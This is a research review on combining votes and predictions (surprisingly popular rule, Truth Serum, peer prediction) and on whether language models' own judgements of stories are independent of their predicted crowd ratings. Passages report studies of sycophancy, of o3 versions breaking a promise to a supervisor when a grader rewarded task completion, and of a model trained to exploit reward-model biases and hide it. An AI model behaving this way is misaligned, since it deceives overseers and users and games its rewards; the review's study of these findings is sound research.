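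The closest evidence comes from Prelec and colleagues, who showed 90 twentieth-century artworks to 20 art professionals and 20 MIT graduate students without art training, and asked which were worth more than $30,000. Most people assume that works this expensive are rare, and a majority vote counts that shared assumption once for every voter. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of calling it expensive, but the majority did so only 10% of the time. The surprisingly popular rule lowered the share of votes needed to classify a work as expensive from 50% to about 25%, which removed the bias against calling works expensive.

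Literary juries may have the same problem. If every juror assumes that masterpieces are rare, a majority may never call any story a masterpiece. But a jury that only needs a shortlist can rank the stories by their share of votes, which requires no threshold and no predictions.

A painting's market price is also a fact, even though buyers' tastes help to set it. The study therefore shows that the rule can correct a shared assumption about prices, but it does not show that the rule can identify the better painting.

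### Language models as voters

The independence assumption is the first to fail when the judges are language models. Kohli's panel of nine models was equivalent to only about two independent judges, and models that make the same mistakes in their answers may also make the same mistakes when predicting one another's answers.

In *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, Liu (2026) had four language models judge 871 code-review items. The surprisingly popular rule and every version of the Truth Serum that Liu tested were about one percentage point less accurate than plain majority vote. A smaller test on 150 general-knowledge and science questions showed the same pattern.

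The differences on code review were statistically significant, with p-values of 0.0039 to 0.031. An exact two-sided test gives these values if the methods differed from majority vote on only six to nine items and majority vote was right on all of them. If so, the methods rarely changed the verdict, and every change that affected accuracy made it worse.

The Truth Serum versions did, however, have 21 to 32% less calibration error than majority vote. A well-calibrated judge that gives its verdicts a probability of 80% is right 80% of the time. Liu attributes the improvement to the method pulling extreme probabilities towards the middle, which reduces overconfidence but occasionally reverses a correct verdict. Liu recommends the method for estimating uncertainty but not for choosing answers. The study compared the probabilities with right answers and not with readers' opinions, so it doesn't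 show whether the method would also improve predicted vote shares for stories.

### Predicting other models

Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in *Consensus is Not Verification*. They gave five open-weight models yes-or-no questions from four sets: 100 on facts, 100 on common sense, 100 about events after the models' training and 35 from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. Each model answered every question 25 times at each of two levels of randomness. They then compared majority vote with the surprisingly popular rule and with votes weighted by confidence or predicted popularity.

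No method gave a consistent improvement. On the factual questions, the surprisingly popular rule was within about two percentage points of majority vote for each model. On future events, every method did about as well as guessing, which was predictable because no way of counting votes helps when none of the voters has relevant information.

The test was too small to rule out a modest benefit. Prelec and colleagues simulated studies in which the rule's assumptions held. With 50 questions and 30 people, only 40% of the simulated studies showed a significant advantage over majority vote. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues had more votes per question, but votes from models that share errors add little information.

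Some of the common-sense results also look wrong. Individual answers from one model were right 62.5% of the time, yet its majority answers were right only 38.9% of the time. This could happen only if the model was close to evenly split on many of the questions it got wrong. But changing the level of randomness altered the most common answer only 1.5% of the time on this set, which suggests that the models' answers were fairly stable. An error in processing the answers seems more likely.

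Denisov-Blanch and colleagues report conflicting results for Humanity's Last Exam. In the main text, they report that reversing the surprisingly popular rule's verdicts gives 80% accuracy, so the rule itself must have been right about 20% of the time. In an appendix, they state that the rule brought large gains on the same questions. The results for individual models support the main text, with accuracies of 8 to 29% for the rule and 9 to 29% for majority vote.

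Reversing the majority vote would have worked about as well. The models tended to choose the wrong answer on most of these 35 questions, so reversing almost any verdict would score highly. The 80% is therefore weak evidence that an answer's surprising popularity is itself a sign that the answer is wrong.

### Good forecasts of the wrong crowd

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also found that models were better at predicting one another's answers than at recognising correct answers. The models' predictions of the vote shares correlated strongly with the actual shares, but their confidence in their own answers correlated only weakly with accuracy.

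The models were prompted to predict what percentage of "language models" would answer yes, so the test doesn't measure how well they predict people. Projection could account for much of their success, because if models usually agree, a model that predicts the others will share its answer will usually be right. The same approach would fail with human readers whose tastes differ from the model's.

Some AI models can agree with each other even when a question has no correct answer. The researchers generated 10,000 strings of 32 random characters, showed each one to the models and told them to choose A, B, C or D. Some pairs of models agreed well above chance, with correlations as high as 0.35. Removing or adding randomness in the models' output barely changed which pairs agreed most.

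Denisov-Blanch and colleagues conclude that the models share biases as well as knowledge. The measure of agreement already corrects for two models both favouring the answer A, so their choices must have depended partly on the string. For instance, they may have tended to pick a letter that appeared in it. A similar bias in judging stories would look like shared taste, and asking the models to predict one another would not reveal it.

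Some evidence supports the rule. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Naman Goel in which surprisingly likely responses were more truthful on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The rule should help most with misconceptions, though Liu's smaller test also included questions from this set and showed no gain.

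### Weighting judges by how often they agree

Researchers can also infer second-order predictions from judges' past answers instead of asking for them. If judge A usually answers yes when judge B does, B's yes predicts A's. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) use such records to build an alternative to the surprisingly popular rule. They also derive the best weights for judges whose accuracy is known.

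With K possible answers, a judge that is right with probability a should have a weight of

log((K − 1)a / (1 − a)).

When there are two possible answers, a judge's weight is the log-odds of being right. A judge with 90% accuracy gets a weight of 2.20 and one with 60% accuracy gets 0.41, so the better judge outvotes five of the weaker ones but not six. If all the judges are equally accurate, the formula reduces to majority vote. Ai and colleagues prove that no other way of combining the votes is more accurate on average, provided that the judges' errors are independent.

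Measuring accuracy requires correct answers, which the developer may not have. The alternative, called inverse surprising popularity, needs only the record of who agreed with whom. For each vote, the surprisingly popular rule subtracts the support that the vote predicts from other judges. The inverse rule subtracts the support that the opposite vote would have predicted. (Denisov-Blanch and colleagues use a similar name for simply reversing the original rule's verdict.)

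With two possible answers, both rules are equivalent to weighted votes. The inverse rule weights each judge by its average rate of agreement with the other judges, and the surprisingly popular rule weights it by its average rate of disagreement. A judge that agrees with the others 70% of the time gets a weight of 0.7 under the inverse rule and 0.3 under the surprisingly popular rule.

This explains why the original rule does worse than majority vote in their analysis. Among judges that are better than chance and err independently, the more accurate ones agree with the others more often, so the original rule gives the best judges the least weight. The rule also succeeded with Philadelphia because people knew that this particular question would fool most voters. The records lack this information because they are averages over thousands of questions, with the answer options shuffled.

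The inverse rule has the opposite weakness when judges share errors. Suppose three judges are each right 70% of the time, and two of them are copies of each other while the third is independent. Each copy agrees with the other judges 79% of the time on average, and the independent judge does so 58% of the time. The rule therefore gives each copy more weight than the independent judge, although the best weighting would give each copy half as much.

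In matters of taste, agreeing with the other judges shows that a judge's taste is conventional. This agreement helps predict majority opinion if the judges' conventions resemble the audience's, but it hurts the prediction if, for example, the judges all like ornate prose and readers don't.

Ai and colleagues report that their methods generally beat majority vote on three datasets, and that combining the accuracy-based weights with the agreement records worked best. One dataset contains multiple-choice exam questions, and another comes from a maternal-health programme. The third, UltraFeedback, contains preferences between chatbot responses, which are closer to matters of taste. But GPT-4 supplied those preferences, so methods that do well on this dataset are predicting another model's opinion.

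### The score as a training reward

Mytsyk and colleagues trained a language model using its Truth Serum score as the reward. They wanted to reduce sycophancy, the tendency of models to change their answers to please the user. The model read a user's opinion on each true-or-false question, then answered the question 64 times, each time also predicting the percentage of "true" answers. Training made responses that scored above the group's average more likely, without using the correct answers.

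The main test used SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, and 100 held-out questions. Before training, a user's opinion changed the model's answer on 23% of the questions, and after training it did so on 4%. The model's accuracy when the user gave an opinion rose from 80% to 93%, while its accuracy when the user gave none fell by a statistically insignificant 2 points.

The theory behind the reward requires the 64 samples to differ. It treats each sample as a separate judge whose honest answer reflects the model's belief, and it requires each judge's answer to carry some information about the others'. If the model always answers "true" and predicts that 100% of samples will do so, the actual and predicted shares are equal. Every response then scores zero, and training has nothing to reinforce, whether the unanimous answer is honest or flattering.

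The predictions must also be realistic. Suppose 40 of the 64 samples answer "true", the model's honest belief, and 24 answer "false" to please the user. If every sample predicts an even split, the information scores are 0.22 for "true" and −0.29 for "false". If every sample predicts 80% "true", the scores become −0.25 and 0.63, and training rewards the answer meant to please the user. The prediction score is supposed to correct this by teaching the model to predict accurately how its own samples will answer. When the researchers removed the prediction score from the reward, the model ended up giving almost the same answer to every question.

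Other results fit the theory less well. Rewarding only the prediction score, which doesn't depend on the answer, cut answer changes by 14 percentage points with an ordinary prompt and by 21 with the training prompt. The full reward cut them by 19 points with either prompt. Mytsyk and colleagues have no tested explanation for this. A scheme that gives larger rewards for rare answers and uses no predictions also cut answer changes, by 15 points, so second-order predictions may not be necessary.

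The improvement didn't carry over well to other models. With the ordinary prompt, answer changes became slightly more common in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, though chance could explain the increases. Answer changes fell by 9 points in Microsoft's Phi-3, but only after the researchers used correct answers to pick a version from before training went wrong. The researchers ran each experiment once. For SmolLM3, training on artificial examples with correct answers reduced answer changes to 1% with about one-eightieth of the computation, so the scoring method makes sense mainly where labels are scarce.

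This reward has a further problem on matters of taste. The model had to predict the percentage of people who would answer "true", but the reward compared its prediction with the percentage of its own samples that answered "true". Mytsyk and colleagues treat the first percentage as a stand-in for the second. On a question such as whether a joke is funny, the reward would teach the model to predict that people find the joke funny as often as its own samples do, so its predicted crowd rating would just copy its own judgement.

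### Rewarding answers that help predict others

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, avoid this problem by leaving the predictions to a separate model. Their method belongs to a family called peer prediction, which scores people's reports by comparing them with other people's reports. The Truth Serum belongs to it too. In their version, a small "expert" model estimates the probability that one participant will give a certain answer, both before and after it has read another participant's answer. The second participant earns

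log P(answer, given the other answer) − log P(answer).

If reading the other answer raises the expert's probability from 10% to 30%, the score is log 3, or 1.10. An empty answer scores zero because it doesn't change the expert's estimate, and a misleading one can score below zero.

In the main experiment, Qiu and colleagues first trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores over those with low ones. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters and no information about which answers were correct. Using a 7-billion-parameter judge's opinions as the reward recovered less of it.

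This experiment repaired deliberate damage, whereas Mytsyk and colleagues reduced a fault that the model already had. Peer-prediction training had little effect on ordinary models. Both methods work best when only some answers are dishonest. Three of the four participants that supplied answers were not told to deceive, and the theory doesn't cover participants who agree to deceive together. Models that share an error could produce a similar pattern without agreeing to deceive, because one wrong answer would help the expert predict the next.

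On taste questions, the reward would favour opinions that help predict other participants' opinions. A taste that nobody shares would earn about zero, even if it was sincere. Training could therefore move a model towards common tastes. This would help it predict a crowd if the other participants were readers, but not if they were copies of the same model.

### Which tests involve taste

Almost none of these experiments tested taste. Liu's code-review items, the four question sets, the peer-prediction questions and the true-or-false questions used to measure sycophancy all had correct answers. Mytsyk and colleagues also ran debates without correct answers, but to succeed a model only had to repeat its first answer when the user objected. The only preference data came from UltraFeedback, where a model supplied the preferences.

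The best data for a test on human taste may already exist. In the art study, Prelec and colleagues also asked all 40 participants to give each of the 90 works a thumbs up or thumbs down, and to estimate the percentage of the art professionals and of the students who would give it a thumbs up. The paper did not use these answers.

The students' answers could show whether surprising popularity identifies works that professionals consider good. For each work, a researcher would subtract the students' average prediction of their group's approval rate from the actual rate, then check whether adding this difference predicts the professionals' approval better than the students' approval alone. If it doesn't, a high score probably reflects tastes the students didn't expect in their group rather than better judgement. With 20 people in each group, the percentages have standard errors of up to 11 points,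 so the researcher could detect only a fairly strong effect.

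## How a model's preferences and its estimates of raters become entangled

Adding a model's own judgement to its predicted crowd rating helps only if the two scores contain different information. A high correlation between them doesn't show whether they do. Both scores may reflect real differences in how much readers like the stories, or the model may derive one score from the other, in which case asking for both adds little.

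### Agreement and dependence

Suppose a model's own judgement correlates with the true crowd rating at 0.70 and its predicted crowd rating at 0.80. If the two scores had nothing in common except the crowd rating, they would correlate with each other at 0.70 × 0.80, or 0.56. A higher correlation means that they share errors. The partial correlation measures how much of the agreement remains after removing the crowd rating from both scores:

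(r_SM − r_S·r_M) / √((1 − r_S²)(1 − r_M²)),

where S is own judgement, M is the predicted crowd rating, and r_S and r_M are their correlations with the true one. In this example the partial correlation is 0 when r_SM is 0.56, 0.47 when it is 0.76 and 0.79 when it is 0.90.

A model's own score for a story and its estimate of raters' scores can share errors even if neither influences the other. For example, the model might overrate long stories in both. Asking the two questions in separate conversations would not fix that, although it might help if the model were copying its first answer into its second.

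Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, asked 35 models whether they agreed with each of 4,407 everyday statements and whether most other people would. They compared the answers with those of 2,046 people, with about 23 people answering for each statement. On average, a model's two answers differed only about 10% of the time.

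Accuracy alone can't explain so much agreement. The models' answers matched the human majority's about 72% of the time on average. If the errors in the two answers had been independent, the answers would have differed on roughly 40% of statements (2 × 0.72 × 0.28). The models must therefore have made mostly the same mistakes on both questions. Some of these shared mistakes could come from a tendency to answer yes, or from statements on which the human majority was too narrow to be reliable.

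The two answers differed most often on aphorisms, which are closer to matters of taste than most of the statements. Claude 3 Opus disagreed that "Eighty percent of success is showing up" but correctly predicted that most people would agree. A model's separate estimate of other people's opinions isn't always more accurate than its own answer, though. GPT-3.5 gave a 95% probability of agreeing that running a country requires experience, but only a 40% probability of saying that others would agree, when 19 of 22 people agreed.

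### Preferences learned from ratings

Developers train chat models to produce text that human raters, or reward models fitted to their choices, score highly. This training may also change which texts the model itself scores highly. Its own judgement would then partly reflect the average taste of past raters, and its prediction of the crowd's rating might draw on the same information. Its judgement would become more accurate for audiences that resemble those raters, but less independent of the prediction.

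The evidence for this is indirect. Nguyen and colleagues also treated each model's probability of answering yes as the share of a simulated population that would do so, and calculated how widely each population shared and recognised its majority's opinion on each statement. These scores correlated with the human ones at 0.43 for Falcon-180B, 0.33 for GPT-3.5 (the earliest GPT model in the comparison) and 0.13 for the newer GPT-4o. Scores from two random halves of the human sample correlated at 0.60. Many of the models gave probabilities close to 0 or 1. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that instruction tuning and preference training push models towards single answers that earn high rewards.

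But these models also differ in size and training data, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of preference training. A model can also become more certain without changing which stories it prefers. A better test would be to get both scores from one model before and after preference training, and check whether they moved closer together on the same stories.

Models might also learn to treat popularity as merit just from reading about what people choose. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) argues that language models copy human behaviour even when it is poor evidence of what is valuable. In one experiment, models were shown that people preferred currencies that were objectively worth less, to test whether the models would favour them too. The paper points out that favouring the popular currency need not be irrational, because people may have had reasons that the model didn't know.

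Stories have no objective measure of quality that could correct a model's mistaken judgement. A model that has read thousands of admiring remarks about a famous novel may repeat that admiration as its own judgement and also use it to predict readers' ratings. Unpublished work by unknown writers is therefore better for testing whether the model's judgement and its prediction are independent.

### False consensus in language models

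A model's opinion may also influence its estimate of other people's. *People will agree what I think* (Choi, Hong and Kim, 2024) tested models for the false consensus effect using four stories from the 1977 study by Ross and colleagues. Each story ends in a choice, such as whether to pay a traffic fine or contest it. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Llama 2 70B and Mixtral 8x7B each answered as 40 invented students, half Korean and half American, with equal numbers of men and women.

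The models' free choices varied too little for the usual comparison. For example, when GPT-4 answered as each of the 40 students, it always chose to write a term paper alone rather than in a group. The researchers therefore told each model which option it had chosen and asked what percentage of people would agree. The table shows how many percentage points higher a model's estimate for an option was when it was told it had chosen that option than when it was told it had chosen the alternative.

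| Choice | People in 1977 | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 2 70B | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Term paper: alone or in a group | 21.5 | 0.3 | 20.0 | 11.3 | 0.9 |
| Supermarket: sign or not | 18.3 | 8.3 | 25.5 | 1.0 | 40.5 |
| Traffic ticket: pay or contest | 20.1 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.3 |
| Space research: vote for or against | 17.2 | 20.0 | 9.1 | 17.8 | 3.3 |

The gaps averaged 19 points for people and 8 to 14 points for the models. Twelve of the models' 16 gaps were statistically significant, but this is weak evidence because 40 students played by one model are not independent participants. Their answers varied so little that even Llama 2's one-point gap was significant.

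The experiment measured the effect of a choice that the researchers put in the prompt, which may differ from the effect of the model's own preference. However, Choi and colleagues report that the effect also appeared when models chose freely and picked both options often enough to compare. As with people, though, a gap isn't necessarily an error.

Choi and colleagues then tried to reduce the effect by changing the prompt. Giving the model reasons against its assigned choice often overcorrected the effect. In the supermarket story, Claude's gap went from 25.5 to −29.5 points and Mixtral's from 40.5 to −33.0, so both models expected most support for the option they had not been assigned. In the space story, the same change removed GPT-4's 20-point gap.

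Step-by-step reasoning reduced Claude's gap from 25 to 7 points in the supermarket story but raised it from 9 to 16 in the space story. When GPT-4 also had to reconsider its reasoning, its supermarket gap rose from 8 to 25. An irrelevant passage raised Llama 2's gap from 1 to 37. Because these changes are so large and erratic, a prompt that works on one set of questions may fail on another.

These models are now old, and there is little evidence on their successors. *HumanStudy-Bench* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the 1977 study on ten newer models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano. It scored how far the models' answers supported the same conclusions as people's, but pooled the false-consensus study with three others on judgement. The average score was 0.38 out of 1, so the models often failed to reproduce human biases, but the pooled score doesn't show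 whether they reproduced false consensus.

### Answers aimed at the grader

A model's answer can also depend on what it expects a grader to reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested four saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of one reinforcement-learning run with no safety training.

They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. For one copy, the documents described an automatic grader that rewarded a certain coding style and users who preferred the opposite style. For the other copy, the documents swapped the two preferences. The researchers then measured the grader's influence as

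The measure is the share of answers in style f when the grader prefers f and users prefer its opposite, minus the share when these preferences are reversed.

Similar pairs of copies set the grader against OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. The grader's influence, averaged over 14 coding tests, grew from the earliest version to the latest. The results changed comparatively little when the documents set two of the other parties against each other.

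The largest effect came from a test of honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, then either keep the promise or break it to finish a task. The latest version broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing tasks and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and 9% of the time when they said the reverse. For the earliest version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

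These results come from one training run and from coding tasks, and the increase was small or uncertain on some tests. The concern for ratings is that a model may answer "How good is this story?" with the score it expects a grader to approve. Its stated judgement would then be a predicted rating for an audience the prompt never named. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account by the same researchers, gives an example of how this could happen. A late version of o3 had to give a random odd number, but it answered 4 when a stray block of text in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers.

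Some models can also deliberately exploit a reward model's biases. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a model trained to do this and to conceal it. Their model shows that such behaviour is possible, but not that it arises in ordinary training.

In Højmark and colleagues' preliminary experiments, when the documents described only one party's wishes, models assumed that other parties wanted the same thing. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain coding style, inferred that the leadership must agree, and adopted it. Similarly, a model that has learned that graders like ornate prose might assume that a magazine's subscribers do too. Its own rating of an ornate story and its prediction of the subscribers' rating would then both be too high.

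### Self-preference and labels

Judges may also favour their own work or, as Awuni and colleagues found, work from their own model family. But a model that writes well should score its own work highly, and it may recognise its own style. Chae, Kim and colleagues tried to separate favouritism from quality and style in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026).

The researchers gave ten models a list of 200 one-sentence story ingredients, such as events, characters and settings. Each model made 30 selections of 20 ingredients for a story, giving 300 selections in total. Since nobody wrote the stories, there was no prose style to recognise. All ten models then scored every selection three times on a 7-point scale for originality, coherence and two other qualities, without being told which model had made it.

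Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores than other models' selections. The gap was 1.09 points for Kimi K2.6, 0.86 for GPT-5.5 and 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.7. Grok 4.3 and a small Qwen model scored their own selections significantly lower than those of other models. Much of this reflected the selections' apparent quality, since nearly every judge scored Kimi's highly.

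Chae and colleagues next adjusted for how generous each judge was and how well each model's selections scored overall, which left judges favoring their own selections by an average of 0.18 points. This advantage fell to 0.003 points when they excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same scores. The only remaining effect was that judges rated their own selections 0.13 points lower for originality.

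Although the average effect was near zero, some judges may have favoured their own work while others marked it down. In an analysis that allowed the effect to vary between judges, its standard deviation was 0.41 to 0.63 points. The measure of quality also came entirely from models, so if all ten overrated the same kind of selection, their shared taste would be counted as quality.

Labels had a clearer effect. For each judge, the researchers matched 40 pairs of selections that it had scored almost equally, with one selection in each pair made by the judge and the other by another model. They labelled each selection either "your own selection" or "another language model", sometimes falsely. The "your own selection" label raised scores by 0.43 points on average, whichever model had made the selection. All ten judges scored selections higher with that label than with the other. Six judges both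 raised their scores for the first label and lowered them for the second, compared with their unlabelled scores.

The effect also appeared in a test on 90 research proposals, though it was smaller and depended on the quality being judged. The judge's own label raised overall scores by 0.20 points on a 10-point scale but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) likewise concludes that the information a model has about its identity controls its preference for itself.

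Chae and colleagues didn't ask the judges to predict readers' ratings. If an ownership label raises the predicted rating as well as the model's own judgement, the two scores will share an error unrelated to readers. A developer can avoid this by removing all information about who wrote each text.

### Raters who use AI

Models can also influence the ratings. If raters paste stories into a chatbot and submit its scores, part of the crowd rating is a model's judgement. Even a few such raters can have a large effect, because their scores all deviate in the same direction, while individual readers' deviations cancel out.

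When some raters submit a model's scores instead of their own, the model looks more accurate but is no better at predicting real readers. Suppose a model's own judgement correlates at 0.70 with the average rating of a large panel of real readers, and any two readers' ratings correlate at 0.25. Suppose also that the model's scores vary as much as a typical reader's. If one rater in ten submits the model's scores, the model's correlation with the panel's average rises to 0.79. If one in five does, it rises to 0.86.

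If readers' taste has changed because they have read a lot of AI prose, however, a model that shares their new taste really does predict them better. Ratings from before chatbots became common would rule out copying but miss any such change. Supervising current raters avoids both problems but costs more.

### Removing the crowd rating

A developer with human ratings can start by checking the partial correlation. If it is close to zero, the two scores have largely independent errors. If it is high, they share errors, but the correlation doesn't show whether one score influenced the other or the same misleading feature of the stories affected both.

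As with panels of judges, noise in the human ratings makes independent errors look shared. In the example where r_SM is 0.56, the partial correlation rises from 0 to 0.23 if each story has only ten readers and the inter-rater correlation is 0.25. Dividing r_S and r_M by the ceiling for a panel of that size before using the formula corrects this. The result is still imprecise for small samples, with a standard error of about 0.14 for 57 stories and 0.10 for 100.

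The developer should also use the same method to collect the model's own score and its prediction of readers' scores. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) compares the spread of opinion that a model states for a group with the spread implied by its word probabilities, and measures how often the most likely answer differs between the two. If the model's own score came from word probabilities and its prediction from a stated number, a difference caused by the methods could look like a difference between the model's taste and that of readers.

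### Changing the audience

Another test needs no human ratings. The developer asks a model to predict how two audiences, such as poets and engineers, will rate each story. In separate conversations, the developer mentions one audience or the other as background but asks for the model's own opinion. If the model's opinion is independent of how it expects the audience to rate the story, it should be the same whichever audience is mentioned.

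The degree of dependence is the slope b in

S_poets − S_engineers = b(M_poets − M_engineers) + noise,

fitted across stories, where the subscript shows which audience the prompt mentioned. A slope of 0 means that own judgement ignores the audience, and a slope of 1 means that it moves as far as the prediction does. Random variation in the predictions pulls the slope towards 0, so the developer should average several answers to each prompt.

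A slope near 0 doesn't prove that the model's preferences are independent of its estimates of raters, because they may reflect the same unnamed audience every time. A positive slope is more informative, but it could also arise because the model reasonably applies different standards to a poem for engineers and a poem for poets. The prompt should therefore make clear that the model's opinion shouldn't depend on the audience.

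The predictions also need checking. If they hardly change between audiences known to disagree, the model may just be presenting its own opinion as an estimate of each audience's.

Højmark and colleagues taught models about graders' wishes through training because a capable model may recognise a preference stated in the prompt as a test. GPT-5.5, for example, treated a conflict between a grader's wishes and users' wishes as a test and sided with the users. A model might likewise recognise an obvious change of audience as a test and keep its own judgement constant because that looks like the right answer.

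### Separate conversations and both orders

If a model gives its own score and its estimate of raters' scores in one conversation, its first answer may influence its second. Several experiments suggest that this influence can be strong. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), AI agents playing survey respondents read an argument with different labels for its source. Between 81% and 93% switched sides when the label said that the argument came from their own previous turn. In every model, fewer switched when the label said that it came from another participant than when no source was given.

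*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, a 2026 study of six open-weight models, found a similar effect on confidence. It reports that models were up to 26% more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when a user supplied the same answer. Presenting the model's answer as the user's reduced the overconfidence.

Asking for the prediction first can cause the opposite problem. In *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models imitate 341 participants in a study of political beliefs. The models gave an opinion, saw other participants' opinions and could then revise their own. In 11 of 12 comparisons, they moved towards the others more consistently than people did. For the six models that didn't reason before answering, the correlation between the gap separating their opinion from the others' and the change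 in their opinion averaged 0.47, compared with about 0.33 for people. A model that has just predicted that readers will love a story may similarly move its own opinion towards that prediction.

A developer can ask for the model's own judgement and its prediction of raters' scores in separate conversations, then ask for both in one conversation, in each order. If the scores correlate at 0.70 in separate conversations and 0.90 in shared ones, sharing a conversation has added to the dependence. If the prediction changes only when it comes second, the model's own judgement is probably influencing it. But separate conversations can't remove dependence that comes from training, since the same model answers both questions.

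A further experiment can test whether a stated opinion changes the prediction. The developer tells the model that it gave a story a 3 or a 9, chosen at random, then asks it to predict the crowd's rating. In other conversations, the developer attributes the same score to a randomly chosen reader. Some change is reasonable in both cases, because anyone's opinion can be evidence. If the prediction changes more when the score is attributed to the model, the model is giving extra weight to the score because it is presented as its own. Justifying that extra weight would require evidence that the model's judgement is more accurate than one reader's.

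### Items on which the model and readers disagree

Stories that the model likes much more or less than readers do give the clearest view of any leak. Suppose that, after rescaling all the scores to the same average and spread, readers give a story a 6, the model's own judgement is 8 and its predicted crowd rating is 7.5. The prediction is three-quarters of the way from the readers' rating to the model's. Across many such stories, the average pull towards own judgement is

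average of (M − Y) / average of (S − Y),

where Y is the crowd rating. Stories that the model underrates need a separate calculation, so that positive and negative gaps don't cancel.

Even a model with independent errors would show some pull, because imperfect predictions tend to be less extreme than the ratings they predict. With the correlations of 0.70 and 0.80 used above, independent errors give an expected pull of 0.10. The expected pull rises to 0.43 if the two scores correlate at 0.76 and to 0.67 if they correlate at 0.90.

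The developer should use different data to choose the stories and to measure the pull. Some stories will appear to divide the model and readers only because a few raters were unusually harsh, and reusing those raters' scores would make both gaps look larger. The developer can avoid this by choosing stories with half the raters and one set of model scores, then measuring with the rest.

This test can show that a model is able to predict a reaction it doesn't share, as Claude 3 Opus did with the aphorism about showing up, but not how often it does so on ordinary stories, where its taste and readers' taste may differ only slightly. A strong pull could also come from a feature of the stories that skews both scores.

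### Whether a model has a taste of its own

One view is that models have tastes distinct from their estimates of people. In the experiment with story ingredients, a simple classifier identified which of the ten models had made a selection with 50.7% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. The models all chose from the same 200 sentences, so the differences came from what they chose rather than how they wrote. In the essay contest, Opus ranked essays with odd premises higher than Haiku did.

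*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) had eight models judge whether arguments would change their minds and compared their answers with people's. The models agreed with one another considerably more than any of them agreed with people. If they were reporting human opinion accurately, they should have matched people better.

The opposing view is that these patterns don't amount to a taste. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) describes the preferences it measured as "those embedded in text generated by LLMs" rather than as preferences the models hold. The label experiment gives this view some support, because a few words about authorship changed the scores for the same selection. But people's ratings also change with what they expect of a writer or a tool, and we don't usually conclude from this that people have no taste.

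A stronger objection is that a model could differ consistently from people because it is consistently mistaken about them. If a model overestimates how much readers like elaborate plots, and its own judgement is just an estimate of what readers like, it will favour elaborate plots in every test and appear to have its own taste. Ten models with ten different mistakes would also make recognisably different selections. Neither the classifier's success nor the models' disagreement with people rules this out.

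The opposing view is that a taste learned from raters can still be the model's own. People also learn what to admire from teachers, critics and friends, and can later dislike a book they know those same people would love. The two views differ on whether the model's judgement would stay the same if its estimates of readers' opinions changed.

The method that Højmark and colleagues used for graders could test this. A researcher would train one copy of a model on documents reporting that readers have come to love elaborate plots, and another on documents reporting that readers are tired of them. The documents would describe readers' tastes but not how AI models judge stories. If the model's own judgement is only an estimate of readers' tastes, it should shift along with the predicted crowd rating. If the predictions change and its own judgement doesn't, the model has a standard that doesn't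 depend on what it expects readers to like. A shift in both would be harder to interpret, because the model might have treated the change in readers' tastes as a reason to revise its own judgement.
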